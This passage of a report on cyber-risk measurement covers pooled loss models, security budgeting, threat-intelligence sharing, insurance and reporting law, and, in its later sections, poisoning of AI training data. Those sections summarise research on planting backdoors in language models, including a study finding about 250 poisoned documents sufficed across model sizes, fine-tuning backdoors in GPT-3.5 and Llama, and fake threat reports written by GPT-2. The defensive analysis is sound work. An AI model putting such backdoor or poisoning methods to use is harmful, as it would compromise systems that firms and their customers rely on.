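
A firm then subtracts the group's average maturity from its own on each control, multiplies the difference by the weight, and adds up the results to get *x*. A value of −0.30 means that its weighted security is 30 percentage points below average. The formula for the index is

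*G* = e^(−4.796*x*)

| *x* | *G* | Expected loss per year | Expected cost of one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | 5.36 | $49,700 | $777,000 |
| −0.30 | 4.22 | $39,100 | $611,000 |
| 0 | 1 | $9,280 | $145,000 |
| +0.35 | 0.19 | $1,730 | $27,100 |

Some of the paper's figures need correcting. It gives $778,917 as the cost of an incident at a firm 30% below average, but the formula produces roughly that number at 35% below. The highest yearly loss it quotes, $49,723, also corresponds to 35% below average. It describes the lowest, $1,732, as "roughly one fifth lower than the average", but that figure is about one fifth of the average, or 81% lower.

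The weights have odd consequences. Suppose the peers average 78% on every control, which is their overall average. A firm that matches them everywhere else but has no multi-factor login gets *x* = −0.78 × 0.019 = −0.015, and its expected loss rises by only about $700 a year. If it scores zero on evaluating employee skills instead, the expected loss rises to about $44,700. The $700 should not be taken as the value of multi-factor login, because the weights are based on what a few firms blamed for four incidents.

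### How much the 25-firm model can support

Because there were only four incidents, the 95% interval for *P* is wide, from about 0.017 to 0.16. Even if $145,000 were exactly the right cost per incident, the average firm's expected loss could be anywhere from $2,500 to $24,000 a year. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the incidents as independent and two of the four happened at the same firm.

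The cost per incident is just as unreliable. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost nearly $5 million in 2024. If one of the 25 firms had suffered a single $5 million breach, the group's average yearly loss would have been $89,280 per firm, almost ten times as high. The participants had expected much larger losses. Several suspected that the firms willing to join such a study are the ones with good security, and Reynolds and colleagues accept that the results may apply only to leading firms in the sector.

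A simulation in the same paper has a similar weakness. It draws three-quarters of incidents from a bell curve centered on $50,000 and the rest from one centered on $450,000, a split borrowed from other sectors. An incident has a 1% chance of costing over $1 million. A $5 million loss would be 15 standard deviations above the higher average, so the simulation would almost never produce one. This makes it a poor guide for directors who want to know how bad an incident could get.

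The curve for *G* has a more basic problem. SCRAM reveals only totals, so the researchers could not see how good security was at the firms that lost money. They assumed that losses grow exponentially as security worsens. They then placed a $450,000 loss at −30%, the average loss at zero and a $50,000 loss at +15%, and fitted a curve to these three points, which they acknowledge involves "a bit of art".

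The fitted curve misses both of the outer points. A curve through the average and the $450,000 point would give a firm at −30% an expected loss of $28,800 a year, while one through the average and the $50,000 point would give $78,000. The $450,000 figure is also doubtful. Members split each loss equally among the controls they blamed, so the table of losses by control implies that no single incident cost more than $325,000. The $450,000 could only be the combined loss of the firm that had two incidents, which isn't comparable to an average per incident.

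Reynolds and colleagues report as a key finding that the weakest firms gain most from improving, and attribute this to the "observed non-linearity of security losses". But the non-linearity is an assumption of their model, not an observation. The model uses an exponential curve, on which each point of improvement cuts the expected loss by about 5%, so firms with the highest expected losses save the most. The conclusion may still be true, but these data don't test it. The model also holds *P* constant, so better security reduces the loss from each incident but not how often incidents happen. That is a strange way to represent a control like multi-factor login, which is meant to keep intruders out.

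Finally, firms rated their own maturity, and nobody checked the scores against account lists or logs. If the four possible answers are evenly spaced, a firm that generously marks its evaluation of employee skills as "fully" instead of "largely" implemented raises *x* by 0.14, which cuts its forecast loss almost in half.

The averages for each control are more reliable than the dollar forecasts, because all 25 firms contributed to the averages and only three contributed data on losses. A firm that scores well below its peers on testing backups has reason to improve, even if the scores are somewhat inflated.

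### The same formula for towns

In *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (2024), Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used SCRAM to collect data from 83 municipalities. They recommend that governments start with security education, incident response and the municipalities with the weakest security. Daniel Weitzner, who worked on both studies, gives worked figures in the lecture slides *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024).

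| Municipality's security | *G* | Expected loss per year | Expected cost of one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below average | 4.75 | $11,980 | $748,729 |
| Average | 1 | $2,523 | $157,688 |
| 10% above average | 0.59 | $1,493 | $93,315 |

The rate behind these figures is 0.016 incidents per municipality per year, a quarter of the rate for the 25 firms. Having more members helps less than expected because, at this rate, the whole group has only about 1.3 incidents a year. The slides also score individual controls out of 100, from 28 for incident response to 80 for backups, but the scores mix the municipalities' answers with a separate insurance survey that used different methods.

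Weitzner proposes that the law protect a firm from liability if it has set aside enough to cover the incident size that the model forecasts for it. The firm would then have met its duty of security. This would be more predictable than arguing about "reasonable" security after every breach. Weitzner's example of the present confusion is the British privacy regulator's penalty against British Airways, which began at £183 million and ended at £20 million. But the forecast depends on the firm's own maturity scores. Firms have little reason to exaggerate their scores in a confidential study, but they would have a strong reason if a higher score reduced the sum they had to hold. Before the law could rely on these forecasts, someone would have to audit the scores, and the model would need data on far more incidents.

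### What the totals give away

SCRAM hides each member's entries, but the totals can still reveal a good deal about a small group. In the 25-firm study, two firms reported losses between $50,000 and $500,000, and a third reported between $5,000 and $50,000. If one of the first two lost $200,000, it can subtract this from the published total of $580,000 and learn that the other two lost $380,000 between them. Since one of those lost between $5,000 and $50,000, the other lost between $330,000 and $375,000. The totals don't include that firm's name, but people in the industry may remember who had an outage that year.

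The losses by control narrow the possibilities further. One combination that fits all the published figures is three firms with losses of $45,000, $235,000 and $300,000. Other combinations also fit, so this is only a guess. But making it required only the published totals and some subtraction, and a member that knew its own loss could rule out many of the alternatives.

After SCRAM's first trial, the platform's developers acknowledged that a small sample might reveal the size of a single incident. Magrefty tested this weakness systematically in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis. He used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints, and found that SCRAM's totals reveal sensitive information about individual members.

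The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result to hide whether any one member's data is in it. This works for a census, but in a group whose losses total $580,000, the noise needed to hide one member's loss of several hundred thousand dollars would also obscure the total.

Randomised response, an older technique, has the same problem. Each firm answers a yes-or-no question truthfully or at random, depending on a coin toss, so that no single answer can incriminate it. The organisers then correct the count for the random answers. If three firms out of 25 had an incident, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about four, too large to be useful. Magrefty proposes a version adapted to small groups, and another method that reports summaries of clusters of similar values. *Beyond Cryptography*, an earlier MIT thesis (Pence, 2022), developed a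 weaker guarantee called deniable privacy for SCRAM's counts, because the platform has few contributors and can tolerate little noise.

Before joining a comparison, a firm should ask which totals the organisers will publish and how many members' data each total will include, because even strong encryption doesn't determine either.

### Turning expected loss into a budget

Once a firm has an estimate of its expected loss, it has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model for this in 2002. In the version that Callegaro and colleagues set out, an attack occurs with probability *p*, succeeds with probability *v* and costs ℓ, so the expected loss is *vpℓ*. Spending an extra amount *z* on security lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to maximise

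(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *pℓ* − *z*

which is the loss it avoids minus what it spends. It should stop when the next dollar would save less than a dollar.

The model assumes that more spending always helps, but that each dollar helps less than the one before. It covers a single period and assumes the firm cares only about its average loss, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million is no worse than a certain loss of $10,000. That assumption doesn't suit a small firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt. The loss includes only what the firm itself pays, so it leaves out harm to customers unless the firm has to compensate them.

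Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of *S*, the best extra spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the simplest case, each dollar removes the same small fraction *k* of the remaining risk, so spending *z* extra dollars reduces an expected loss *E* to *E*e^(−*kz*). The best spending is then ln(*kE*)/*k*, or nothing if *kE* is below 1. As a share of *E*, that is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which reaches its maximum of 1/e when *kE* = e.

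The firm at *x* = −0.30 has an expected loss of $39,000 a year. If each extra $5,000 a year halves its remaining risk, it should spend about $12,200 more a year, or 31% of the expected loss, which would cut that loss to about $7,200. A firm with average security and the same options should spend only about $1,800 more. The 37% figure is a ceiling, so a firm that treats it as a target will usually overspend.

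The 25 firms have average revenue of $920 million, but the ceiling for the average firm is about $3,400 a year on top of what it already spends. A finance director who sees a ceiling that low should doubt the estimate of expected loss before concluding that the firm's security is nearly complete. If the group had suffered the one extra $5 million breach, the same rule would have set the ceiling at $32,800.

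The ceiling also fails for some functions that satisfy all the assumptions. Suppose the expected loss is $12,000, and each $1,000 of spending removes a tenth of the original risk, until $10,000 has removed all of it. Every $1,000 spent saves $1,200, so the firm should spend $10,000, which is 83% of the expected loss. The model requires diminishing returns, and returns here are constant, but making them diminish very slightly would hardly change the answer. If removing all the risk cost closer to $12,000, the share would approach 100%.

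According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved independently that the rule holds if *S* is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Some real controls probably break this condition. For the bank with 50 administrator accounts, adding a second login factor to the last unprotected account may remove more risk than adding it to the first did.

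The model is also a reason to question the advice to help the weakest first. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, *S* = *v*^(*az*+1), spending 1/*a* dollars squares the chance that an attack succeeds. That lowers the chance from 50% to 25% for a moderately weak system, but only from 90% to 81% for a very weak one. If an attack is certain to come, a successful one would cost $100,000 and 1/*a* is $15,000, the spending reduces the expected loss by $25,000 in the first case and $9,000 in the second. The firm should therefore spend the money on the moderately weak system but not on the very weak one. The Defense Gap Index implies the opposite order. Both recommendations depend on the shape of an assumed curve, so a manager would do better to estimate what a particular fix would achieve on a particular system.

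Attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new vulnerability, which a yearly average doesn't show. Callegaro and colleagues extend the model with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one of their simulations, each attack directly sets off 0.6 more on average. Their model firm spends more when attacks increase, and in their numerical tests this approach did significantly better than a fixed plan. A firm could therefore keep part of its security budget in reserve instead of committing all of it at the start of the year.

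### Insurance for a poisoned model

Firms can also pay an insurer to carry some of the risk. Reynolds and colleagues treat $9,280 as the "fair price" of a year's cover for an average member of their group. A real premium would be higher because insurers must cover their costs and make a profit. Real policies also have exclusions and deductibles. The study gives no comparable figure for data poisoning. None of its 22 controls concerns training data, so firms would have had no obvious place in the spreadsheet to record a loss from a poisoned model.

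A firm's cyber policy may not cover such a loss. Coverage depends on the policy's wording, starting with the event it insures against. If the policy pays only after unauthorised access to the firm's own systems, it might cover losses caused by an intruder who changed the labels in a fraud database. It might not cover losses from poisoned web pages that the firm collected itself, since nobody broke in. It might also not cover a pretrained model that was already poisoned when it arrived, because any break-in happened at the supplier or earlier in the supply chain.

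The types of loss a policy covers matter as much. Suppose a poisoned fraud model lets through €400,000 of theft, and the bank spends another €100,000 on investigating and retraining. A policy that covers only the investigation and retraining, with a €50,000 deductible, would pay €50,000, a tenth of the total. The bank would also have to show that someone poisoned the model and it didn't just perform badly, which is hard without a record of who changed the training data and when. Because a backdoor can stay hidden for months, the poisoning, the loss and the discovery may fall in different policy years.

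Before renewing its policy, the firm can ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers losses caused by an intruder who alters labels, by poisoned public data, and by a poisoned model from a supplier. If the insurer won't confirm cover for one of these, the firm should assume it would bear that loss itself when it sets the security budget.

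## Sharing threat and incident information between firms

Pooled averages show a firm where it lags behind its peers, but they arrive months after the incidents and contain nothing it can search for in its own logs. Firms therefore exchange details of individual attacks to learn what intruders are doing now. They usually do this through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body that collects reports from firms in one industry and circulates them to the rest. Firms also report to government agencies, and security staff call people they know at other firms. These calls are quick and can be frank, but each one warns only one firm.

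### From one bank's incident to another bank's warning

Suppose an intruder tricks a contractor at the bank's labelling company into typing a password into a fake login page. The account has no second factor, so the intruder logs in that night and changes the labels on 300 payments from "fraud" to "legitimate". An analyst notices the burst of changes on Monday morning. After securing its own systems, the bank identifies the information that another bank could use.

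| What the bank can share | In this incident | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators, which are traces that software can search for | The address of the fake page, and the internet address the intruder logged in from | Days or weeks |
| Method | A password-only login at night, then bulk changes from "fraud" to "legitimate" | Months or years |
| Failed control | No second factor on contractors' accounts | Until recipients have checked their own accounts |
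| Lesson | Include suppliers' staff in every account review | Indefinitely |

An intruder can get a new internet address in minutes but needs much longer to change how they work. The "pyramid of pain", which the security analyst David Bianco introduced in 2013, ranks indicators by how hard they are for attackers to replace.

The bank's staff remove the names of customers and the contractor, and a lawyer checks the draft. They then add a handling label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how widely they may share the warning. RED restricts it to the people in the exchange, AMBER to recipients' organisations and their clients, and GREEN to the wider security community. CLEAR sets no limit. The bank chooses AMBER, so recipients can't forward the warning to the labelling company without the bank's permission, because that company is their supplier and not their client.

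The bank writes the warning in STIX 2.1, a standard format that security software can read directly. Each indicator is a separate record with a start date and, optionally, an expiry date and a confidence score. Other records describe the method and link it to the indicators. The bank describes the method in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the US nonprofit MITRE. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted the same vocabulary for its revised incident form in November.

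On Wednesday the ISAC removes the bank's name, finds that another member has reported the same fake page, and sends the warning to all its members. A second bank's software searches 90 days of logs and finds 40 logins from the intruder's internet address. That address belongs to a commercial privacy service, and 39 of the logins came from ordinary customers who use it. Blocking the address would have locked out those customers to stop one intruder who may no longer be using it.

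An analyst then searches for the method and finds that the fortieth login came from a contractor's account that had changed 210 labels twelve days earlier. The second bank restores the labels before its next retraining and tells the ISAC about the match, which gives other members more reason to act. It could do this only because it kept 90 days of logs and recorded every label change. Without those records, it could have blocked the fake page but would not have known that its labels had already been changed.

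### Why firms take more than they give

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses whether a firm would choose to share security information that benefits its competitors. It extends Gordon and Loeb's budgeting model to two firms. In the model, when the firms share information, part of what each spends on security also protects the other.

Without sharing, the firm with an expected loss of $39,100 a year, for which every extra $5,000 halved the remaining risk, spends about $12,200 and still expects to lose $7,200, a total of $19,400. If it shares information with an identical firm, each dollar one firm spends might protect the other as much as 50 cents of the other's own spending. Each firm would still want the same protection, but could get it by spending *z*, where *z* + *z*/2 = $12,200. That makes *z* about $8,100 and lowers each firm's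 total cost to $15,300.

A firm can do even better by taking information and giving none. Its partner learns nothing, so it goes back to spending $12,200. The first firm benefits from all of that spending and needs to spend only $6,100 itself. The table gives one firm's total yearly cost in each case.

| | The other firm shares | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | $15,300 | $19,400 |
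| This firm does not | $13,300 | $19,400 |

Sharing information never lowers a firm's own cost, whatever the other firm does. If sharing also takes a little staff time or risks an embarrassing leak, each firm does better by not sharing, so both end up paying $19,400.

Even firms that share honestly spend too little on security, because each ignores the benefit to its partner. If both spent $10,100 instead of $8,100, each firm's total cost would fall to $14,900. Sharing doesn't change the level of security in this example. In the general model, sharing can raise or lower security, but it always reduces what each firm spends.

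Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reach a more optimistic result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms compete for customers and choose how much security information to share and how much to invest in security before they set prices. Sharing and investment reinforce each other, so a firm that does more of one gives its rival a reason to do more as well. The benefits are larger for big firms and in more competitive industries, which is surprising, since close rivals would seem to have the most reason to withhold information. The result depends heavily on whether customers notice and reward better security, which seems more plausible for a cloud provider than for a factory.

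Based on the cost table, two incentives could make sharing the better choice. An ISAC could send nothing to members that contribute nothing, which would raise the cost of taking information without sharing any from $13,300 to $19,400. But the ISAC would have to distinguish firms that hide incidents from firms that have had none, and a firm could meet a quota with worthless reports. A subsidy of just over $2,000 a year for each firm that shares would also be enough. Protection from lawsuits makes sharing cheaper, but a firm would still save $2,000 by only taking information.

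### Whether sharing prevents breaches

Neither model measures how much a dollar of one firm's security spending is worth to another firm. The 50 cents above is a made-up figure. We also lack good evidence that joining a sharing group reduces a firm's breaches. A simple comparison of members with non-members could mislead in the same ways as comparing firms with and without a security control. The better studies measure the steps between joining a group and having fewer breaches.

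*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment that tested notices about websites spreading malicious software. After 16 days, 62% of the sites covered by a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45% of those with no notice. Notices with minimal detail did about as well as none. This is good evidence that specific warnings work, but a notice that a firm's own website is infected is easier to act on than a warning about an attack on someone else.

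Threat feeds can also have poor coverage. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial vendors. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. For the indicators they shared, one vendor was on average a month behind the other. Pooling indicators could therefore add a lot, but a firm that subscribes to one feed and finds no matches has learned very little about whether it has been attacked.

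Participation can also collapse. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The law protecting such sharing was in force throughout, so legal protection was evidently not enough to sustain it.

### The law in December 2026

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing of threat indicators and defensive measures among firms and with the government. It exempts shared information from freedom-of-information requests, limits firms' liability and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

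The Act is set to expire after December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions, with some gaps between them. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on the bill at the start of November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

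The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that companies can't tell whether they can rely on CISA 2015 in the long term. When the Act lapsed in 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing information and others declined to say, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. A sharing agreement should therefore state what members will do if the Act lapses again.

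Reporting to an authority is a separate duty, with its own deadlines.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | An estimated 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet in force |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | In force |
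| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | Applies through national laws |

The figures for critical infrastructure come from the 2024 proposal, as described in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, and the final rule may differ. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, and Mascellino reported that it was still pending on November 10. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

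The securities deadline starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but a complicated incident can still take weeks to assess. NIS2 also requires member states to make voluntary sharing between firms possible. EU banks report under a separate law for the financial sector, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires a first notice of a major incident no later than 24 hours after discovery.

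These laws cover some kinds of poisoning more clearly than others. The proposed US rule covers substantial incidents that jeopardise the integrity of information "without lawful authority". That could include an intruder relabelling a bank's fraud records, if the damage were large enough. As with insurance, the argument for coverage is weaker when the firm itself collected the poisoned web pages. It is similarly unclear whether the 2015 Act protects a firm that warns others about such pages. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but that may not settle the question.

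### What victims tell investors

Annual reports are a public source of information about incidents. To test how much they reveal, Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, sorted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity from 314 annual reports by 61 listed US companies. An independent database had recorded all 61 as victims of ransomware between 2018 and 2021.

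A quarter of the companies didn't mention ransomware in any of the reports. Some may have called the attack a "cybersecurity incident" or judged it too small to disclose, so they weren't necessarily hiding it. But companies were much more willing to describe possible harm than actual harm. After the attack, 97% warned that an incident could damage their reputation, while 27% acknowledged that one had. In the report for the year of the attack, only 55% described how they had responded.

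Only 14 companies gave a dollar loss. They were nine of the 16 that mentioned insurance when describing the damage and five of the 45 that didn't. Adams and Moore suggest that companies that file a claim are more likely to know what an incident cost. If so, some companies don't report losses because they don't know them, and a stricter disclosure rule alone would not fix that.

Nineteen companies called their incident immaterial. Six of them gave a figure, and their median loss was $17.9 million, compared with $44.5 million for the eight other companies that gave one. Because the difference was not statistically significant, Adams and Moore conclude that investors learn little from the label, but fourteen companies are too few to establish that. Losses exceeded 1% of revenue in one of the six "immaterial" cases and four of the other eight. If the label were unrelated to the size of the loss,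 a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the data fit a useless label and a moderately useful one about equally well.

Newer rules have led companies to write more about cybersecurity. In 2023 reports with a new mandatory section on the subject, the median company made 19 statements about how it manages the risk, compared with one when the researchers excluded that section. They have not yet analysed whether those statements are specific.

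Even the best disclosures do little to help another firm's security team. Adams and Moore single out the insurer CNA Financial's disclosure as unusually informative. CNA gave the month of the attack, said that ransomware had disrupted its network and that the intruder had copied personal data, and described calling in forensic experts. But the passages they quote contain no indicator that another firm could search for and don't explain which control failed. A firm can use such reports to learn that a supplier has had an incident, and should then ask the supplier for the missing details.

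### Reports about attacks on AI

MITRE keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, which lists training data poisoning as a technique. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ordinary security models don't fully capture the ways an attacker can get into an AI system.

MITRE also runs an exchange for AI incidents, which a firm with a poisoned model can use. According to MITRE, anyone can submit a report through a public website, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations worked on the exchange. According to MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), the reports extend STIX 2.1 with details of the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident.

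The US government has planned an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) since July 2025. In February 2026 officials were still discussing how to avoid duplicating private groups, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and the centre does not appear to have opened since. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* favours using the existing centres instead. This makes sense for a bank, because its fraud model and its login system face the same criminals. A poisoned public dataset is harder to handle this way, because its users could be in any industry.

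The Gold Eagle project has been running since July 2026. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes it as a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. It helps firms patch ordinary software and was not set up to collect reports of poisoned models.

In August, a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. One security specialist quoted there points out that misbehaving AI agents often leave nothing to patch and no signature to match. Poisoned models present the same problem, so a report about one needs different information from an ordinary warning.

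Suppose a third bank retrained its fraud model on altered labels before it received the warning about the labelling company. Its report could look like this.

| What to report | The third bank's entry | What a recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data or model affected, with version and hash | Fraud labels, March 3 export | Check whether it uses the same file |
| How the poison got in | A contractor's account at the labelling company | Review its own accounts for that supplier |
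| Dates | Labels changed March 2, model retrained March 10 | Find models trained in that period |
| What the poisoned samples have in common | Frauds above €5,000 relabelled as legitimate | Search its own training data |
| Measured effect | Missed 30% of such frauds, up from 5%, when tested on corrected labels | Judge how urgent the problem is |
| Checks that failed | Overall accuracy barely changed | Stop relying on accuracy alone |
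| What fixed it | Restoring the labels and retraining | Plan the same repair |

An incident report should give the effect as a number and state the test method, because "the model performed poorly" could describe ordinary variation in performance. The dates matter more than in an ordinary warning, because blocking a malicious web address today does not repair a model that has already learned from poisoned data.

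If the attack planted a backdoor, the trigger is both the most useful and the most dangerous detail in the report, because anyone who learns it can use it against every copy of the model still in service. STIX lets a sender put different handling labels on different parts of a report, so the firm could send the trigger under RED to the model's supplier and known users, and give the wider group only the model's name, version and hash.

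### When the shared data is itself poisoned

Security companies train their detectors on malware samples and labels that others contribute, which gives attackers a way to poison the detectors. Someone exploited this kind of sharing by submitting near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal. False warnings can also get legitimate software blocked.

Errors spread because security companies copy one another. Reuters reported in 2015 that the antivirus company Kaspersky had tested this in 2010 by creating ten harmless files and telling VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other security companies had also declared the files dangerous.

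A firm might guard against this by acting only when three of its five sources agree. If each source is wrong about a file 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong together about 0.12% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, all five will be wrong together 5% of the time, more than 40 times as often. The firm should therefore find out where each source gets its labels before relying on agreement between sources.

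Some poisoned data would pass a vote even if every participant voted honestly. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who hides a pattern in harmless programs and contributes them to a shared feed. Everyone correctly labels the programs harmless, but a detector trained on them learns to associate the pattern with safety and may then let through malicious software that contains it.

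Written threat reports can also be faked. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write fake reports. The security professionals who reviewed them took most of the fakes for real, and current models write far better than GPT-2.

ISACs remove contributors' names because firms would otherwise not share information, but recipients then can't tell whether 500 samples came from 50 members or from one stolen account. An ISAC can instead give each contributor a fixed pseudonym and keep the real names to itself. Recipients can then limit how much of their training data comes from any one contributor and, if an account turns out to be compromised, remove everything it sent and retrain.

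## Working out who could poison the training data, and how much poison it takes

A warning about altered labels helps a firm only if it knows which of its models were trained on them. To find out, the firm can map the path data takes into each model, from where someone first writes it to the training run. It then marks who can add or change data at each point and estimates how many samples each person could place. Finally, it ranks the routes by how many samples an attacker could get in and how much harm those samples could do.

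Suppose the bank is fine-tuning a support model to draft replies to customers. It uses 40,000 examples, each pairing a question with a good answer. Of these, 30,000 come from past customer chats, 4,000 come from web pages about banking products, and contractors write the other 6,000. These figures are invented. The bank bought the underlying model from a supplier that had pretrained it on internet text.

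| Point on the path | Who can write there | Most samples one of them could place | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's pretraining data | Anyone who publishes online | Unknown | Whole documents |
| Customer chats | Customers | About 150 | The question only |
| Contractors' examples | 12 contractors | 500 | Question and answer |
| Web pages | Owners of 200 websites | About 20 | The text of their pages |
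| Folder holding the finished dataset | Five employees and two automated accounts | 40,000 | Everything |

The 500 and the 20 are averages (6,000/12 and 4,000/200). The figure for customers is based on a fraudster who controls ten accounts and starts five chats a day on each for 60 days. That makes 3,000 chats, and the bank keeps one in 20 for training, so about 150 enter the dataset. Because bank staff write the replies, the fraudster can put an odd phrase in the questions but can't choose what the model learns to answer.

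The folder is easy to forget because a list of data sources doesn't include it. The drawing should show the path the files take, including any script that reformats them. To test it, the bank can trace random examples from the finished dataset back to their origins. If the drawing leaves out a route that supplies 10% of the data, the bank has a 35% chance of missing that route with ten examples, but only a 4% chance with 30.

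Existing checks reduce these numbers less than managers may expect. Suppose one contractor poisons 100 of their 500 examples, and a reviewer at the bank reads 25 of the 500. The reviewer will almost certainly read at least one poisoned example, but if they recognise only one in ten of the poisoned examples they read, there is still a 60% chance that they notice none (0.98^25).

Whether 20, 150 or 500 samples should worry the bank depends on how many an attacker needs.

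### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. That made large models look safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same share. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

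The researchers trained half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. For the largest models, this came to 260 billion tokens. They trained the other half, all of the two smaller sizes, on half or double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its prompt contained a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

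With 250 documents, models of every size acquired the backdoor, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest dataset, but 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train a 600-million-parameter model. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the smallest.

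The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German. They tried datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and at each size the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Those samples make up at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. According to a formula the team fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times as large needs only about 17% more poisoned samples to reach 80% success. The success of a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests also depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples.

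The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on how the firm trains the model, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. When the researchers lowered the learning rate from the highest setting they tried to the lowest, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

The pretraining result has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour because the model doesn't have to learn any particular wording, and an attacker would mainly use it to make a model useless on some topic. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The researchers tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so 250 is not a precise threshold, and 150 might have worked.

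The backdoors also faded with more training. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor in another model. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5, 100 corrective examples cut the rate below 30%. Those examples taught the model to reply in English to questions in German, however, so a firm could write them only if it already knew what the backdoor did.

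### Why the count can matter more than the share

The share of poison mattered in the fraud model with one learned number because every genuine payment affected the same threshold. A larger model can learn separate rules for separate situations.

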